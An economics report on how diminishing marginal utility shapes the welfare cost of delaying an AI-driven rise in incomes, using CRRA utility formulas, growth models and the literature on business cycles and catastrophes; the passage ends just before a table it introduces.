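# What it costs in welfare to delay an AI-driven leap in incomes: diminishing marginal utility and satiation

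## Why lost output overstates the cost of a delay

Advanced AI may make people many times richer than they are today, and slowing its development postpones that gain. The welfare loss from a delay is the wellbeing people miss because the gain comes late. Economists usually expect lost output to overstate this loss, because extra consumption does less for people the more they already have. The size of the overstatement depends on the shape of the curve that relates a person's wellbeing to their consumption.

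*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses $40,000 as a round figure for what the average person in the United States consumes in a year. If AI would permanently raise such a person's consumption a hundredfold next year, to $4 million a year, a one-year delay would mean $3.96 million in lost output, or 99 years of their present consumption. But the person would only live one more year as they do now before becoming just as rich.

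Lost output counts every dollar equally, and by that measure the delay costs 99 years of consumption. That figure is hard to believe given what the money would have bought. The first few thousand of the missing dollars might have cleared a debt or paid for an operation, while the last few thousand would have gone on things the person would barely have noticed.

(The example assumes that people spend what they earn. One person could borrow against a coming windfall, but humanity as a whole has nobody to borrow from.)

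### Utility and marginal utility

Utility is a number that represents how well off a person is. Here it depends mostly on how much the person consumes in a year. Its units are arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer, so a difference in utility is meaningful only when compared with another difference.

Marginal utility is the gain in utility from a little more consumption. Suppose a person has a utility of 10 when consuming $20,000 a year, 16 at $40,000, 20 at $60,000 and 22 at $80,000. Each step adds $20,000, but the gain in utility shrinks from 6 to 4 to 2. Because marginal utility diminishes in this way, a graph of utility against consumption rises more and more slowly, a shape economists call concave. The average dollar in a large windfall therefore adds less utility than the first, and the gap widens as the windfall grows.

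Diminishing marginal utility is easy to confuse with inequality aversion. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) separates them with the example of a hundred-dollar bill that could go to a poor person or a rich one. The poor person may benefit more from it, which is diminishing marginal utility. But even if the rich person would benefit just as much, perhaps because they are out of cash and need a taxi home, someone might hold that the poor person has a stronger claim because they are worse off overall. That is inequality aversion, a moral judgement about whose gains should count for more, which the shape of one person's utility curve does not settle.

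### The CRRA family

To get numbers out of a curve one needs a formula, and most of the economics of this subject uses the same one. For consumption c, the CRRA utility function is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) when γ is not 1, and u(c) = ln c when γ is 1.

The corresponding marginal utility is c^(−γ), or 1 divided by c to the power γ. Here γ (gamma) is the elasticity of marginal utility, meaning the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one per cent. Many authors write it as η. CRRA stands for "constant relative risk aversion". The name refers to risk because a person whose utility curve bends more sharply is also less willing to gamble with their income. Risk aversion is "constant" because γ is the same at every level of consumption, so a one per cent rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by the same percentage for a farm labourer and a billionaire.

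The table uses three values of γ to show the range of results. It sets both present consumption and present marginal utility to 1, so one unit of utility is the value of a year's consumption at the present level if every dollar of it were worth as much as an additional dollar is today.

| γ | Value of an extra dollar at 100 times present consumption | Gain from the first, second and third doubling of consumption | Ceiling on the total gain |
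|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same as now | 1, 2, 4 | None |
| 1 | One hundredth of its value now | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | None |
| 2 | One ten-thousandth of its value now | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1 |

Lost welfare equals lost output only if γ is 0, a value almost nobody thinks realistic. The curve is then a straight line. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In these units, a year's delay of a hundredfold rise reduces output by 99. It reduces welfare by the same amount if γ is 0, but by about 4.6 if γ is 1 and 0.99 if γ is 2. A fairly small change in γ can therefore change the estimate several-fold.

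### Why some of these curves have a ceiling

The doublings also show why the curve levels off for some values of γ. Each doubling adds 2^(1−γ) times as much utility as the last. When γ is above 1, this ratio is below 1, so the gains shrink by a constant factor and have a finite sum. For γ = 2, the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their total never exceeds 1. When γ is exactly 1, every doubling adds the same amount, so utility has no upper limit. When γ is below 1, each doubling adds more utility than the last, even though each extra dollar still adds less than the one before it. At γ = 0.5, each doubling adds about 1.4 times as much as the last.

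Utility is therefore bounded when γ is above 1 and unbounded when γ is 1 or less. The difference has little effect on ordinary economic questions, where incomes might double in a generation, but a large effect when incomes might rise a thousandfold. Jones considers a singularity in which AI makes consumption infinite. Utility then becomes infinite if γ is 1 or less, but only reaches its upper bound if γ is above 1.

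Even if utility has an upper bound, a delay may still cause a large loss of welfare, because people may be far below that bound. When γ is 2, a hundredfold rise in consumption gives someone 99 per cent of all the utility that further consumption could ever give them. When γ is 1.1, the upper bound is 10 units, and the same rise gives them only about 37 per cent.

When γ is above 1, the formula gives negative utilities, which seems to make life worse than being dead. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and adds a constant to the formula so that the utility of being alive is positive. That constant is then the ceiling on utility. It doesn't affect how much welfare someone who lives through a delay loses, because it cancels when we compare their utility with and without the delay, but it does matter when the comparison involves death.

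Satiation is a stronger claim than bounded utility. A satiated person gains nothing from consuming more, while someone with bounded CRRA utility always gains something, however little. People do seem to reach satiation with particular goods. The essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* discusses Luis Garicano's suggestion that people may come to feel they have enough of a product and lose much of their interest in buying it, however cheap it gets. But that suggestion is about single products, and someone with enough shoes may still want a larger house or a longer holiday. People would be satiated with consumption as a whole only if there were nothing more worth having.

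Bostrom discusses a similar idea about length of life. On what he calls the "full cup" view, a person is like a cup that about seventy years will fill, after which more years add little value. He rejects the view, partly because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness, which may be what makes extra years look unattractive. A similar doubt applies to consumption, because people who say they have enough are judging by what money can buy today.

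### Delay and forfeiture

So far, the person in the example eventually gets the hundredfold rise. They would lose much more if they never got it. Suppose they have 40 years to live. A one-year delay, in which the same path of rising incomes arrives a year later, replaces one of 40 rich years with an ordinary one. A permanent ban forfeits the rise altogether, so all 40 years are ordinary and the loss is 40 times as large if each year counts equally. People arguing about slowing AI often confuse the two, weighing the whole value of a transformed economy against a policy that would postpone it by a year or two. From here on, "cost" means the welfare cost of a delay unless otherwise stated.

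Most current proposals are for delays. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes two reasons to consider a delay of about a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that if the leading developers stopped, their closest rival would catch up in roughly a year, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety work. The AI Futures Project recommends a longer delay in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 in which the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told the news site Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that they want the abundance but also want to avoid the risks on the way to it.

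Delaying a technology by ten years may delay higher incomes by less. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which AI at the level of top human experts already drives double-digit and even triple-digit annual growth in the 2030s, and a dividend paid to every citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The essay's writer contributed to the scenario and supports it. If anything like this scenario happened, people would wait ten years for superintelligence but far less time for most of the benefits of higher incomes. The welfare lost to a delay therefore depends on people's incomes during it.

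The same delay can also look large or small depending on the period measured. Gan models an AI company that devotes computing power to safety research before pushing ahead, and estimates what its customers give up. Under one policy, which delays no milestone by more than a year, they lose 13 per cent of the value of services over five years, but all of the value over the first two years. Gan allows for diminishing returns by valuing each month's services at the square root of their quality-adjusted quantity, which is the CRRA curve with γ at 0.5. But the estimate measures the value of one company's services to its customers, not how well people's lives go.

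A delay can also mean losing the gains altogether. Bostrom's list of ways a pause on AI might go wrong includes a short moratorium becoming a permanent ban without anyone having chosen one. For the person with 40 years to live, even a one-in-forty chance that the pause never ends nearly doubles the expected loss from a year's delay.

### Two reactions

Some people new to this problem conclude that delay does little harm. If AI is going to make everyone rich, they will be rich for the rest of their lives whether it starts this year or next, and a rich person gains little from extra income. If γ is 2 or higher, the welfare lost by waiting a year is at most one year of present consumption, valued at what an extra dollar is worth now, even if the riches on offer are unlimited. That loss looks small next to a real reduction in the risk of disaster.

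Others think that this reasoning overlooks the poor and the dying. It uses a representative person with the average income, but most people live on far less than the American average. Jones puts living standards in the United States at around 50 times those in the least developed countries. With that gap, an extra dollar is worth 50 times as much to the poorer person if γ is 1, and 2,500 times as much if γ is 2. A high γ reduces the welfare loss from a delay for people who are already well off, but it makes the loss to the poor larger relative to theirs, provided the new wealth would have reached the poor.

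And some people will not live to see the end of the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out, or some 62 million a year. If AI would have brought treatments that saved some of them, those people permanently lose years of life as well as consumption. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should, other things equal, prefer earlier dates than people who are comfortable and secure. *Introducing Plan A*, which supports delay, concedes that holding back technology, even in small doses, has historically led to "preventable poverty, misery, and mass death", but defends the delay because the danger in this case is so much greater.

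Both reactions are partly right, and doing the calculation in order shows how much each should count. The first step is to measure one person's loss from a delay in utility. Utility has no natural unit, so the next step is to convert the loss into something people can weigh, such as a share of their consumption. Both results depend on γ, so the third step is to choose a value for it and decide whether the benefits of consumption really have a ceiling. The calculation can then replace the representative person with actual people at different incomes and add the years of life that earlier medical progress might save. Only then can the total loss from delay be compared with how much the delay might reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

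## Calculating what one person loses from a delay

The size of the loss depends on whether the higher incomes arrive all at once or build over decades as growth speeds up. Each case has a short formula, derived for this report, and readers can check every step with a calculator. Closely similar formulas appear in the literature.

### A sudden jump

Measure consumption so that the person's present level is 1. AI is about to raise it, at once and for good, to k. If the jump comes a year late, the person spends one year consuming 1 instead of k, and their other years stay the same. Assume for now that every year counts equally, that their consumption would not otherwise grow, and that the delay does not change how long they live. The loss is then one year's utility at k minus one year's utility at 1:

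loss = u(k) − u(1)

= k^(1−γ)/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ)

= (k^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

When γ is 1, the loss is ln k − ln 1, which is just ln k.

Present consumption and present marginal utility are both 1 here, so these results are already in years of present consumption, valued at present marginal utility.

| γ | Loss if k = 10 | Loss if k = 100 | Loss if k is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 | No limit |
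| 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | No limit |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

When γ is above 1, k^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the loss approaches but never exceeds 1/(γ−1). If γ is 2 or more, estimating the loss therefore requires only a rough idea of how much richer AI would make people. At γ = 2, the loss is 0.90 if they become ten times richer and 0.99 if they become a hundred times richer. At γ = 0.5, the same difference in k changes the loss fourfold.

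Growiec and Prettner (2025) use the same utility function in *The Economics of p(doom)*, writing θ for γ, and give the same ceiling. But consumption of 1 means bare subsistence in their model, so their ceiling is the most anyone could gain over subsistence, not over life today. They try θ values of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. As θ rises from 0.7 to 2, the loss from delaying a hundredfold jump by a year falls from 9.9 years of consumption to 0.99.

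Some values of γ in the literature don't belong in this formula. Bostrom uses a CRRA curve with γ at 0.26, a figure from health economics, but that curve applies to quality-adjusted years of life. It describes how much less someone values a tenth extra decade of life than a first, not how much less they value additional consumption. Using 0.26 here would put the loss from delaying the hundredfold jump at about 39 years of consumption.

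### What "valued at present marginal utility" means

At γ = 2, having unlimited abundance a year sooner is worth one year of present consumption, valued at present marginal utility. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $40,000. They would pay less than this, because paying the full amount would leave them nothing to consume that year, which is infinitely bad at γ = 2.

The phrase means that every dollar in the total is valued at what one extra dollar is worth today. If 40,000 people who each live on $40,000 give up one dollar each, their combined loss of utility is almost exactly 1 in the table's units. Taking all $40,000 from one of them does far more harm, because each dollar lost reduces that person's utility by more than the one before.

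To find what one person would really pay, let s be the share of a single year's consumption that they give up. Their consumption falls from 1 to 1 − s for that year, which costs them

u(1) − u(1−s) = ((1−s)^(1−γ) − 1)/(γ−1).

They should be willing to pay until this equals 1/(γ−1), the value of getting unlimited abundance a year sooner. Cancelling the γ−1 leaves (1−s)^(1−γ) = 2, and therefore

s = 1 − 2^(−1/(γ−1)).

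At γ = 2 the share is one half, so the person would give up $20,000 of their $40,000. At γ = 3 they would give up 29 per cent, and at γ = 1.5 they would give up 75 per cent. As γ falls towards 1, the share approaches 100 per cent.

At γ = 1 there is no longer a ceiling, but for any finite jump the person would give up a fraction 1 − 1/k of a year's consumption to avoid the delay. For a hundredfold jump, that means living on $400 for the year. At γ = 0.5 the question has no sensible answer. The formula puts the loss from consuming nothing for a year at only 2 and the loss from delaying a hundredfold jump at 18, so the person would choose to starve to avoid the delay. This is a good reason not to trust a curve with γ below 1 over such large changes.

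Analysts commonly value benefits at one fixed marginal utility. Davidson (2022), in *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates that research spending produces 45 times as much welfare per dollar as giving cash to someone who earns $50,000 a year. So $20 billion of research does as much good as giving $900 billion to people on $50,000, if each dollar is valued as highly as the first. That comes to 18 million years of such a person's income. Davidson also states the benefit as a 10 per cent rise for one year in the incomes of 180 million people, which is the same total. A fixed marginal utility works well there because each person gains only a small amount. With a delayed leap, each person loses a very large amount, so the figure in the table differs from the sum a person would pay.

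Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six years of consumption, so a loss of 1 in the table, or one year of consumption, is worth about two months of life. The share s applies to only one year's consumption, and the share that a person would give up permanently is much smaller. People with different incomes also start with different "present" marginal utilities.

### Growth that speeds up

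An overnight leap is the extreme case. Jones also considers an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year without AI (g₀) and by 10 per cent with it (gₐ). The person starts with consumption of 1, and a delay postpones the switch from g₀ to gₐ by D years.

This case runs over decades, so it needs a discount rate. Let θ be the effective rate at which later years count for less, either because of pure time preference or because the person may have died by then. Jones uses 2 per cent, the sum of a 1 per cent yearly chance of death and 1 per cent for time preference net of births.

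At any date t after the switch, consumption has grown slowly for D years and fast for the other t − D years, so

ln c = g₀D + gₐ(t − D) = gₐt − (gₐ − g₀)D.

A delay of one year therefore lowers the person's consumption at every later date by about gₐ − g₀, or 8 per cent here. Because their income still grows by 2 per cent during the wait, they reach each later level of income about nine and a half months late rather than a full year.

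Losing a small fraction x of consumption c costs x × c × c^(−γ), which is x × c^(1−γ). Without the delay, c at date t would be e^(gₐt). The cost at that date is thus

(gₐ − g₀) × e^((1−γ)gₐt).

Discounting at θ and adding up over all dates from now on gives

loss per year of delay = (gₐ − g₀) × ∫ e^(−(θ + (γ−1)gₐ)t) dt = (gₐ − g₀)/(θ + (γ−1)gₐ).

At γ = 1, an 8 per cent cut causes a yearly loss of 0.08 whether the person is rich or poor. A 2 per cent discount rate makes all future years together count for 50 present ones, so the total loss is 50 times 0.08, or 4 years of consumption. At γ = 2, the same cut matters less as the person grows richer. The yearly loss shrinks by 10 per cent a year on top of the discounting, so the future counts for only 1/0.12, or 8.3 years, and the total loss is 0.67 years of consumption. At γ = 3, it is 0.36 years.

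The table keeps g₀ and θ at 2 per cent and raises gₐ. Thirty per cent is the top of Growiec and Prettner's range for the historical growth of computing power. They think output might grow as fast as computing power once AI can do all the work.

| γ | gₐ = 10% | gₐ = 30% | gₐ = 100% | Unlimited gₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 49 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1 |
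| 3 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

The last column repeats the last column of the jump table for these values of γ. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the formula by gₐ, which gives

(1 − g₀/gₐ)/(θ/gₐ + γ − 1).

As gₐ grows without limit, g₀/gₐ and θ/gₐ both go to zero, and the loss approaches 1/(γ−1). This is the expected result, because infinitely fast growth is a jump in income. At any finite growth rate, the loss is below that limit.

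The formula holds only if θ + (γ−1)gₐ is positive. If γ is below 1 and growth is fast, each year's welfare loss from the delay can grow faster than the discount rate shrinks it, and the sum then has no finite value. With γ at 0.7 and growth of 20 per cent, the discount rate would have to be above 6 per cent for the formula to hold.

### Checking the growth formula

The formula is a first-order approximation that assumes a short delay. Jones gives an exact expression for welfare under constant growth, which can be used to check the approximation. When γ = 2 and consumption starts at 1, a person's discounted welfare is 1/(θ + g) below its ceiling. If growth of 10 per cent starts today, the shortfall is 1/0.12, or 8.33.

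If the switch comes a year late, the first year, at 2 per cent growth, contributes a shortfall of 0.98. The later years contribute 8.33 as before, but multiplied by 0.961 because they start a year later and from consumption that is 2 per cent higher, which gives 8.01. The total is 8.99, so the person loses 0.65 years of consumption from the delay, compared with 0.67 from the formula. The exact figures at γ = 1 and γ = 3 are 3.96 and 0.35, so the approximation is good enough for a one-year delay.

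Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, considers a parallel to the γ = 1 case, in which all science stops for a year. Growth then slows for one year, after a lag, and incomes are about 0.25 per cent lower from then on. With logarithmic utility, the income part of the loss is that percentage multiplied by the number of discounted years that people will live. Clancy discounts at 2 per cent a year, so with a constant population the multiplier would be about 50 and the loss about an eighth of a year's income per head, before allowing for the lag. The loss from delaying the switch to 10 per cent growth is 32 times as large, because the delay lowers incomes by 8 per cent instead of 0.25 per cent.

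The discount rate has a large effect on the loss when γ is 1 and a fairly small one when γ is higher. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2 to 5 per cent. With growth of 2 and 10 per cent, going from the lowest of these rates to the highest cuts the loss from a year's delay from 40 years of consumption to 1.6 if γ is 1, but only from 0.78 to 0.53 if γ is 2. At γ = 1 most of the loss lies decades ahead, so discounting has longer to reduce it, whereas at γ = 2 half of the loss falls in the first six years. Someone with exactly 40 years to live who did not discount the future would lose 3.2 years of consumption at γ = 1 and 0.79 at γ = 2.

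A market interest rate is the wrong number to use for θ. As Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, points out, one reason for discounting money is that people will be richer later and get less from each dollar. The term (γ−1)gₐ already allows for that, so an interest rate would count the same thing twice. (The Ramsey rule, which builds a discount rate for money out of time preference, γ and growth, shows how the parts fit together.)

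### Longer delays

In the jump case, a person's loss is proportional to the length of the delay, unless they die before the jump and miss the gain entirely. A person who waits ten more years for a hundredfold rise in income loses the equivalent of 46 years of present consumption at γ = 1 and 9.9 years at γ = 2.

Ord reaches a similar result for humanity as a whole. If a small delay shifts the entire path of the future, the loss is roughly the length of the delay multiplied by the difference in value between a year at the end of the path and a year now. A one-year delay adds another year like the present at the start and removes a year at the end, so what happens in between and how long the future lasts hardly matter.

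This depends on the end date staying fixed. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers the case in which humanity's own technology causes its end, so faster progress brings the end sooner. Advancing progress by a year then means that humanity reaches the better years sooner but has one fewer year in total. A year's delay in that case adds a year at the present standard of living and takes nothing away. The jump formula instead assumes that the person's date of death is fixed.

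In the growth case, the loss rises less than proportionally with the length of the delay, because later years of waiting count for less. The exact loss from a delay of D years is the first-order figure multiplied by (1 − e^(−aD))/a, where a is θ + (γ−1)g₀. The results below use growth rates of 2 and 10 per cent and θ of 2 per cent.

| γ | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 10 years | The switch never comes |
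|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 36 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 5.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 2.7 | 6.1 |

A high γ makes the loss from a short delay small, but even at γ = 3, a person who misses out on fast growth altogether loses six years of present consumption.

### When the leap is far off

Both formulas so far assume that the leap would otherwise happen now. If it is T years away and later years are discounted at a rate of ρ a year, the loss from delaying a jump is multiplied by about e^(−ρT). Discounting hardly matters for a leap due next year, since even a 5 per cent rate removes only a twentieth of the loss. For a leap 20 years away, a rate of 1 per cent leaves 82 per cent of the loss, and a rate of 3 per cent, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, leaves 55 per cent. With γ = 2, a 3 per cent rate and a hundredfold rise 20 years away, a person would lose 0.54 years of present consumption from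 a year's delay, instead of 0.99.

If γ is above 1, ordinary growth before the leap shrinks the figure further, because the person will be richer by then and the unit of measurement is the utility of an extra dollar today. Twenty years of 2 per cent growth reduce the figure by another third at γ = 2 but leave it unchanged at γ = 1.

Using a positive ρ is open to dispute. Ord uses zero, partly because it is hard to distinguish in experiments between a real preference for earlier benefits and weakness of will, and partly because people seem roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to somebody else. A person who lives to see the leap loses as much from a year's delay then as they would from one today, and using a positive ρ only gives that loss less weight now.

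Clancy gives future people's welfare full weight, and uses a 2 per cent rate to allow for the chance that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide. Of the 2 per cent, 1.6 points are the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. That makes sense for a study of ordinary science, but using the rate to calculate the loss from delaying AI would be a mistake, because it would reduce the value of the leap to account for the chance that the leap happens.

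Time preference always reduces the loss from a delay, but it can still favour launching AI sooner. In Bostrom's models, where waiting makes AI safer, a higher discount rate leads to later launch dates if AI would only lengthen lives. If AI would also make life much better, a higher rate can lead to earlier dates. This is because the good years that people miss by waiting would come soon, so discounting barely reduces their value, while it greatly reduces the value of the later centuries of life that the extra safety protects.

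## Expressing the loss as a share of consumption: lessons from business cycles and disasters

A loss in years of present consumption is awkward to interpret, because it differs from the sum anyone would pay. Economists who compare policies more often ask what share of their consumption people would give up, in every year from now on, to avoid a loss. That share is the consumption-equivalent loss. If a person prefers path A to path B, it is the share s that solves

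U((1 − s) × A) = U(B),

where U is the discounted utility of a whole path of consumption. A loss of 3 per cent means that the person would be equally content with path B or with 97 per cent of path A. The measure became standard through a long argument about the cost of recessions.

### What recessions cost

In *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Lucas asks how much it would be worth to a person if their consumption kept its usual trend but lost all its ups and downs.

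Set the trend level of consumption to 1 and marginal utility at that level to 1. In a year when consumption is above trend by a fraction x (or below it, if x is negative), utility differs from its trend value by about

x − ½γx².

The first term values the extra consumption at the trend's marginal utility. The second corrects for the fact that marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Over many years the ups and downs in x cancel out, but x² is always positive, and its average is the variance, σ². Volatility therefore costs ½γσ² a year. Giving up a small share s of trend consumption costs s, so

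s ≈ ½γσ².

Between 1947 and 2001, the standard deviation of US consumption around its trend was 3.2 per cent. With γ at 1, the formula gives half of 0.032 squared, or about 0.05 per cent of consumption. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would pay about $20 a year to eliminate business cycles. Even with γ at 4, the top of the range Lucas gives for work in macroeconomics, they would pay about $80.

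Lucas contrasts this with policies that change how much an economy produces in the long run. He puts the gain from ending 10 per cent inflation at 1 per cent of income, and the gain from abolishing US taxes on capital income at 2 to 4 per cent of consumption.

Changes in growth matter even more. Lucas first made the business-cycle calculation in a 1987 book, *Models of Business Cycles*, which also put the welfare loss from growth falling from 3 to 2 per cent a year at 20 per cent of consumption. The book's figures fit logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95 a year. Weighted by that discounting, the average year is 19 years away, when consumption on the faster path is (1.03/1.02)^19, or 1.20, times consumption on the slower one. One percentage point of growth is therefore worth about 400 times as much as removing all business cycles.

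### Objections to the figure

Recessions do most of their harm to the people who lose their jobs, and an average hides this. In a model built by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, families cannot fully insure themselves against unemployment. Removing business cycles was worth 0.1 per cent of consumption on average, but 4 per cent to unemployed people with little wealth. Many families with middling wealth were worse off without cycles.

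Kjetil Storesletten, Chris Telmer and Amir Yaron found larger gains: 0.6 per cent on average with γ at 2, and 2.5 per cent with γ at 4. In their model, a recession makes individual earnings riskier, and a young worker who has bad luck suffers from it for much of their career. A research summary in the Economic Dynamics Newsletter supports both assumptions, using macroeconomic history back to 1930. Lucas replies that accepting these assumptions would raise his estimate only about fivefold, leaving it well below 1 per cent. He concedes that his conclusion assumes unemployment insurance at post-war levels.

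*The Cost of Business Cycles under Endogenous Growth* (2003), by Gadi Barlevy, argues that fluctuations can also lower the growth rate. If investment in knowledge achieves less in bursts than at a steady pace, a volatile economy grows more slowly than a stable one with the same average investment. An earlier version of the paper put the gain from stability as high as 7 per cent of consumption. Lucas calls this line of research promising, but says the result depends on a parameter for which there is little evidence.

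In a later survey, Barlevy (2005) concludes that Lucas significantly understated the cost of post-war volatility. But he allows that Lucas may still be right about policy, because governments may be unable to offset the shocks that cause it. The larger estimates mostly come from models in which a bad year has a lasting effect on a person's earnings or on the economy's growth.

### Rare disasters

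In the CRRA formula, γ sets both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to consume less now in order to consume more later. Financial markets seem to imply a different value for each. Lucas points out that if γ were above about 2.5, people in an economy growing at 2 per cent would demand a higher return on their savings than the 5 per cent they get. But if ordinary fluctuations are the only risk, γ has to be perhaps 50 or 100 to explain why shares return so much more than bonds.

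Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil proposed utility functions with one number for risk aversion and another for willingness to shift consumption over time. Thomas Tallarini used such a function with very high risk aversion and found that fluctuations cause a welfare loss equal to 10 per cent of consumption. Lucas doubts that people are so risk-averse, since nobody has found such high values in the insurance people buy or in the extra pay for risky jobs.

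*Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro, 2009) uses the same kind of utility function but adds a small chance of a very large fall in output. A risk aversion of 3 to 4 is then enough to explain the returns on shares. In this model, people would give up around 20 per cent of GDP every year to remove the risk of disasters, and about 1.5 per cent to remove ordinary fluctuations, 30 times Lucas's 0.05 per cent. The estimate is higher than Lucas's partly because Barro uses a higher risk aversion, and partly because a bad year in his model lowers output permanently, while in Lucas's calculation consumption returns to its trend.

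The evidence on disasters comes from long national records. Barro and José Ursúa studied output in 36 countries from 1870 to 2006. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, report that Barro and Ursúa found a 3.6 per cent yearly chance of a fall of at least 10 per cent, with an average fall of 20.8 per cent. Many of these falls occurred during the two world wars and the Great Depression, so the number of independent cases is small. Barro and Ursúa (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, had data on output for 40 countries and on consumption for 28, but adding countries does not increase the number of these shared events.

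A rough calculation shows how such figures could lead to an answer near 20 per cent. With logarithmic utility, a permanent 20.8 per cent fall in consumption lowers utility by 0.233 in every later year. A 3.6 per cent chance of such a fall each year lowers the expected growth of log consumption by 0.84 percentage points. If people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, they would give up about 15 per cent of their consumption to remove the risk.

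*Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* finds that countries later regain roughly half of the consumption they lose in a disaster, so the welfare loss is smaller than in simpler models that treat the whole fall as permanent.

Barro's value of 3 to 4 measures aversion to risk, so it does not belong in the formula for a delay. If the higher incomes are certain to come and only the date changes, the delay involves no risk, and its welfare cost depends on how people value consumption at different levels and dates. The CRRA formula uses a single parameter, γ, for both this valuation and risk aversion, but Barro's utility function separates them.

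### Why the shares do not add up

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why adding or subtracting consumption-equivalent losses gives wrong answers when the losses are large.

In their simplest example, a person consumes 1 today and expects to consume 1 later, but each of two catastrophes would halve the later amount. With γ at 2 and no discounting, the person would give up 40 per cent of consumption in both periods to avert either catastrophe. To avert both, the person would give up 60 per cent rather than 80, because someone who has already given up 40 per cent has less left and loses more welfare with each further dollar.

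Suppose now that averting each catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption. The person does best to avert only one, even though they would give up as much as 40 per cent to avert either on its own. Total utility is −5 if they avert neither, −4.62 if they avert one and −4.73 if they avert both.

Martin and Pindyck also apply rough numbers to seven real threats, including a pandemic, climate change and nuclear terrorism. With γ at 4, the shares of consumption that people would give up to avert each threat alone add up to 91 per cent, but they would give up only 44 per cent to avert all seven together. With γ at 2, the figures are 46 and 34 per cent. The problem disappears with logarithmic utility, where the usual rule of averting whatever is worth more than it costs works for each threat separately.

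The same mathematics applies to events that raise consumption, which Martin and Pindyck call bonanzas. So if the loss from delaying AI and the gain from the resulting reduction in risk are each expressed as a share of consumption, subtracting one share from the other can give the wrong answer. The safe method is to add up the gains and losses in utility and convert only the total into a share of consumption.

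### Why deaths weigh more than lost consumption

Most of this literature treats a catastrophe as a fall in consumption, but a pandemic can kill many people and leave the survivors about as rich as before. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck put both kinds of loss on one scale. They start from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay people accept for a dangerous job. Estimates run from 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and they use 7. (This is close to Jones's six years of consumption for a year of life.)

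With γ at 2, a death then counts as much as an 88 per cent fall in that person's consumption. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population does over six times as much harm as one that cuts everyone's consumption by a tenth. This is again because of diminishing marginal utility, since people who lose a tenth of their consumption can give up what they value least, while those who die lose everything.

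An outbreak that killed 5 per cent of people, roughly the share killed by the 1918 influenza, would be as bad as a 26 per cent fall in everyone's consumption. If γ is 3 and there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that kills, on average, about 4 per cent of the population, people would give up around 10 per cent of their consumption to remove the threat.

Martin and Pindyck warn against taking the scale too literally. People's choices about small risks do not show what a society would pay to prevent mass death. If each life is valued at 7 times lifetime consumption, the lives of all Americans are worth about four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. Even at a multiple of 2 or 3, people would be willing to give up about 4 to 9 per cent of consumption to remove the threat of pandemics.

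### A share of which path?

In the earlier growth example, delaying the switch from 2 to 10 per cent growth by a year leaves the person's consumption about 8 per cent lower at every date after the first year.

To express this as a share of the accelerated path, one asks what percentage of that path they would give up to avoid the delay. But giving up 8 per cent of the path also lowers consumption by 8 per cent at every date. The two losses are almost identical, so the person is indifferent between them whatever the shape of their utility curve. The answer is about 8 per cent at every γ. (The exact figures for γ of 1, 2 and 3 are 7.6, 7.3 and 7.0 per cent, because the gap takes a year to open.)

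Expressing the loss as a share of consumption hides diminishing marginal utility, although it still matters as much. After 40 years, consumption on the accelerated path is 55 times today's level, so 8 per cent of it is over four times what the person consumes now. With γ at 2, losing that 8 per cent would reduce their utility no more than losing 0.15 per cent of their consumption would today.

Curvature reappears if the share comes from the ordinary path, on which consumption grows by 2 per cent for ever. Giving up a small share s of that path costs about s/(θ + (γ−1)g₀) in utility. Setting this equal to the loss from the delay, which is (gₐ − g₀)/(θ + (γ−1)gₐ), gives

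s ≈ (gₐ − g₀) × (θ + (γ−1)g₀)/(θ + (γ−1)gₐ).

With θ at 2 per cent, the last fraction is 1 when γ is 1, a third when γ is 2 and about a quarter when γ is 3. Solving without the small-share approximation gives 7.7, 2.6 and 2.1 per cent.

The choice of path matters even more for a sudden jump. The table adds the case of a person who has 40 years to live, does not discount the future, and gets a hundredfold rise a year late.

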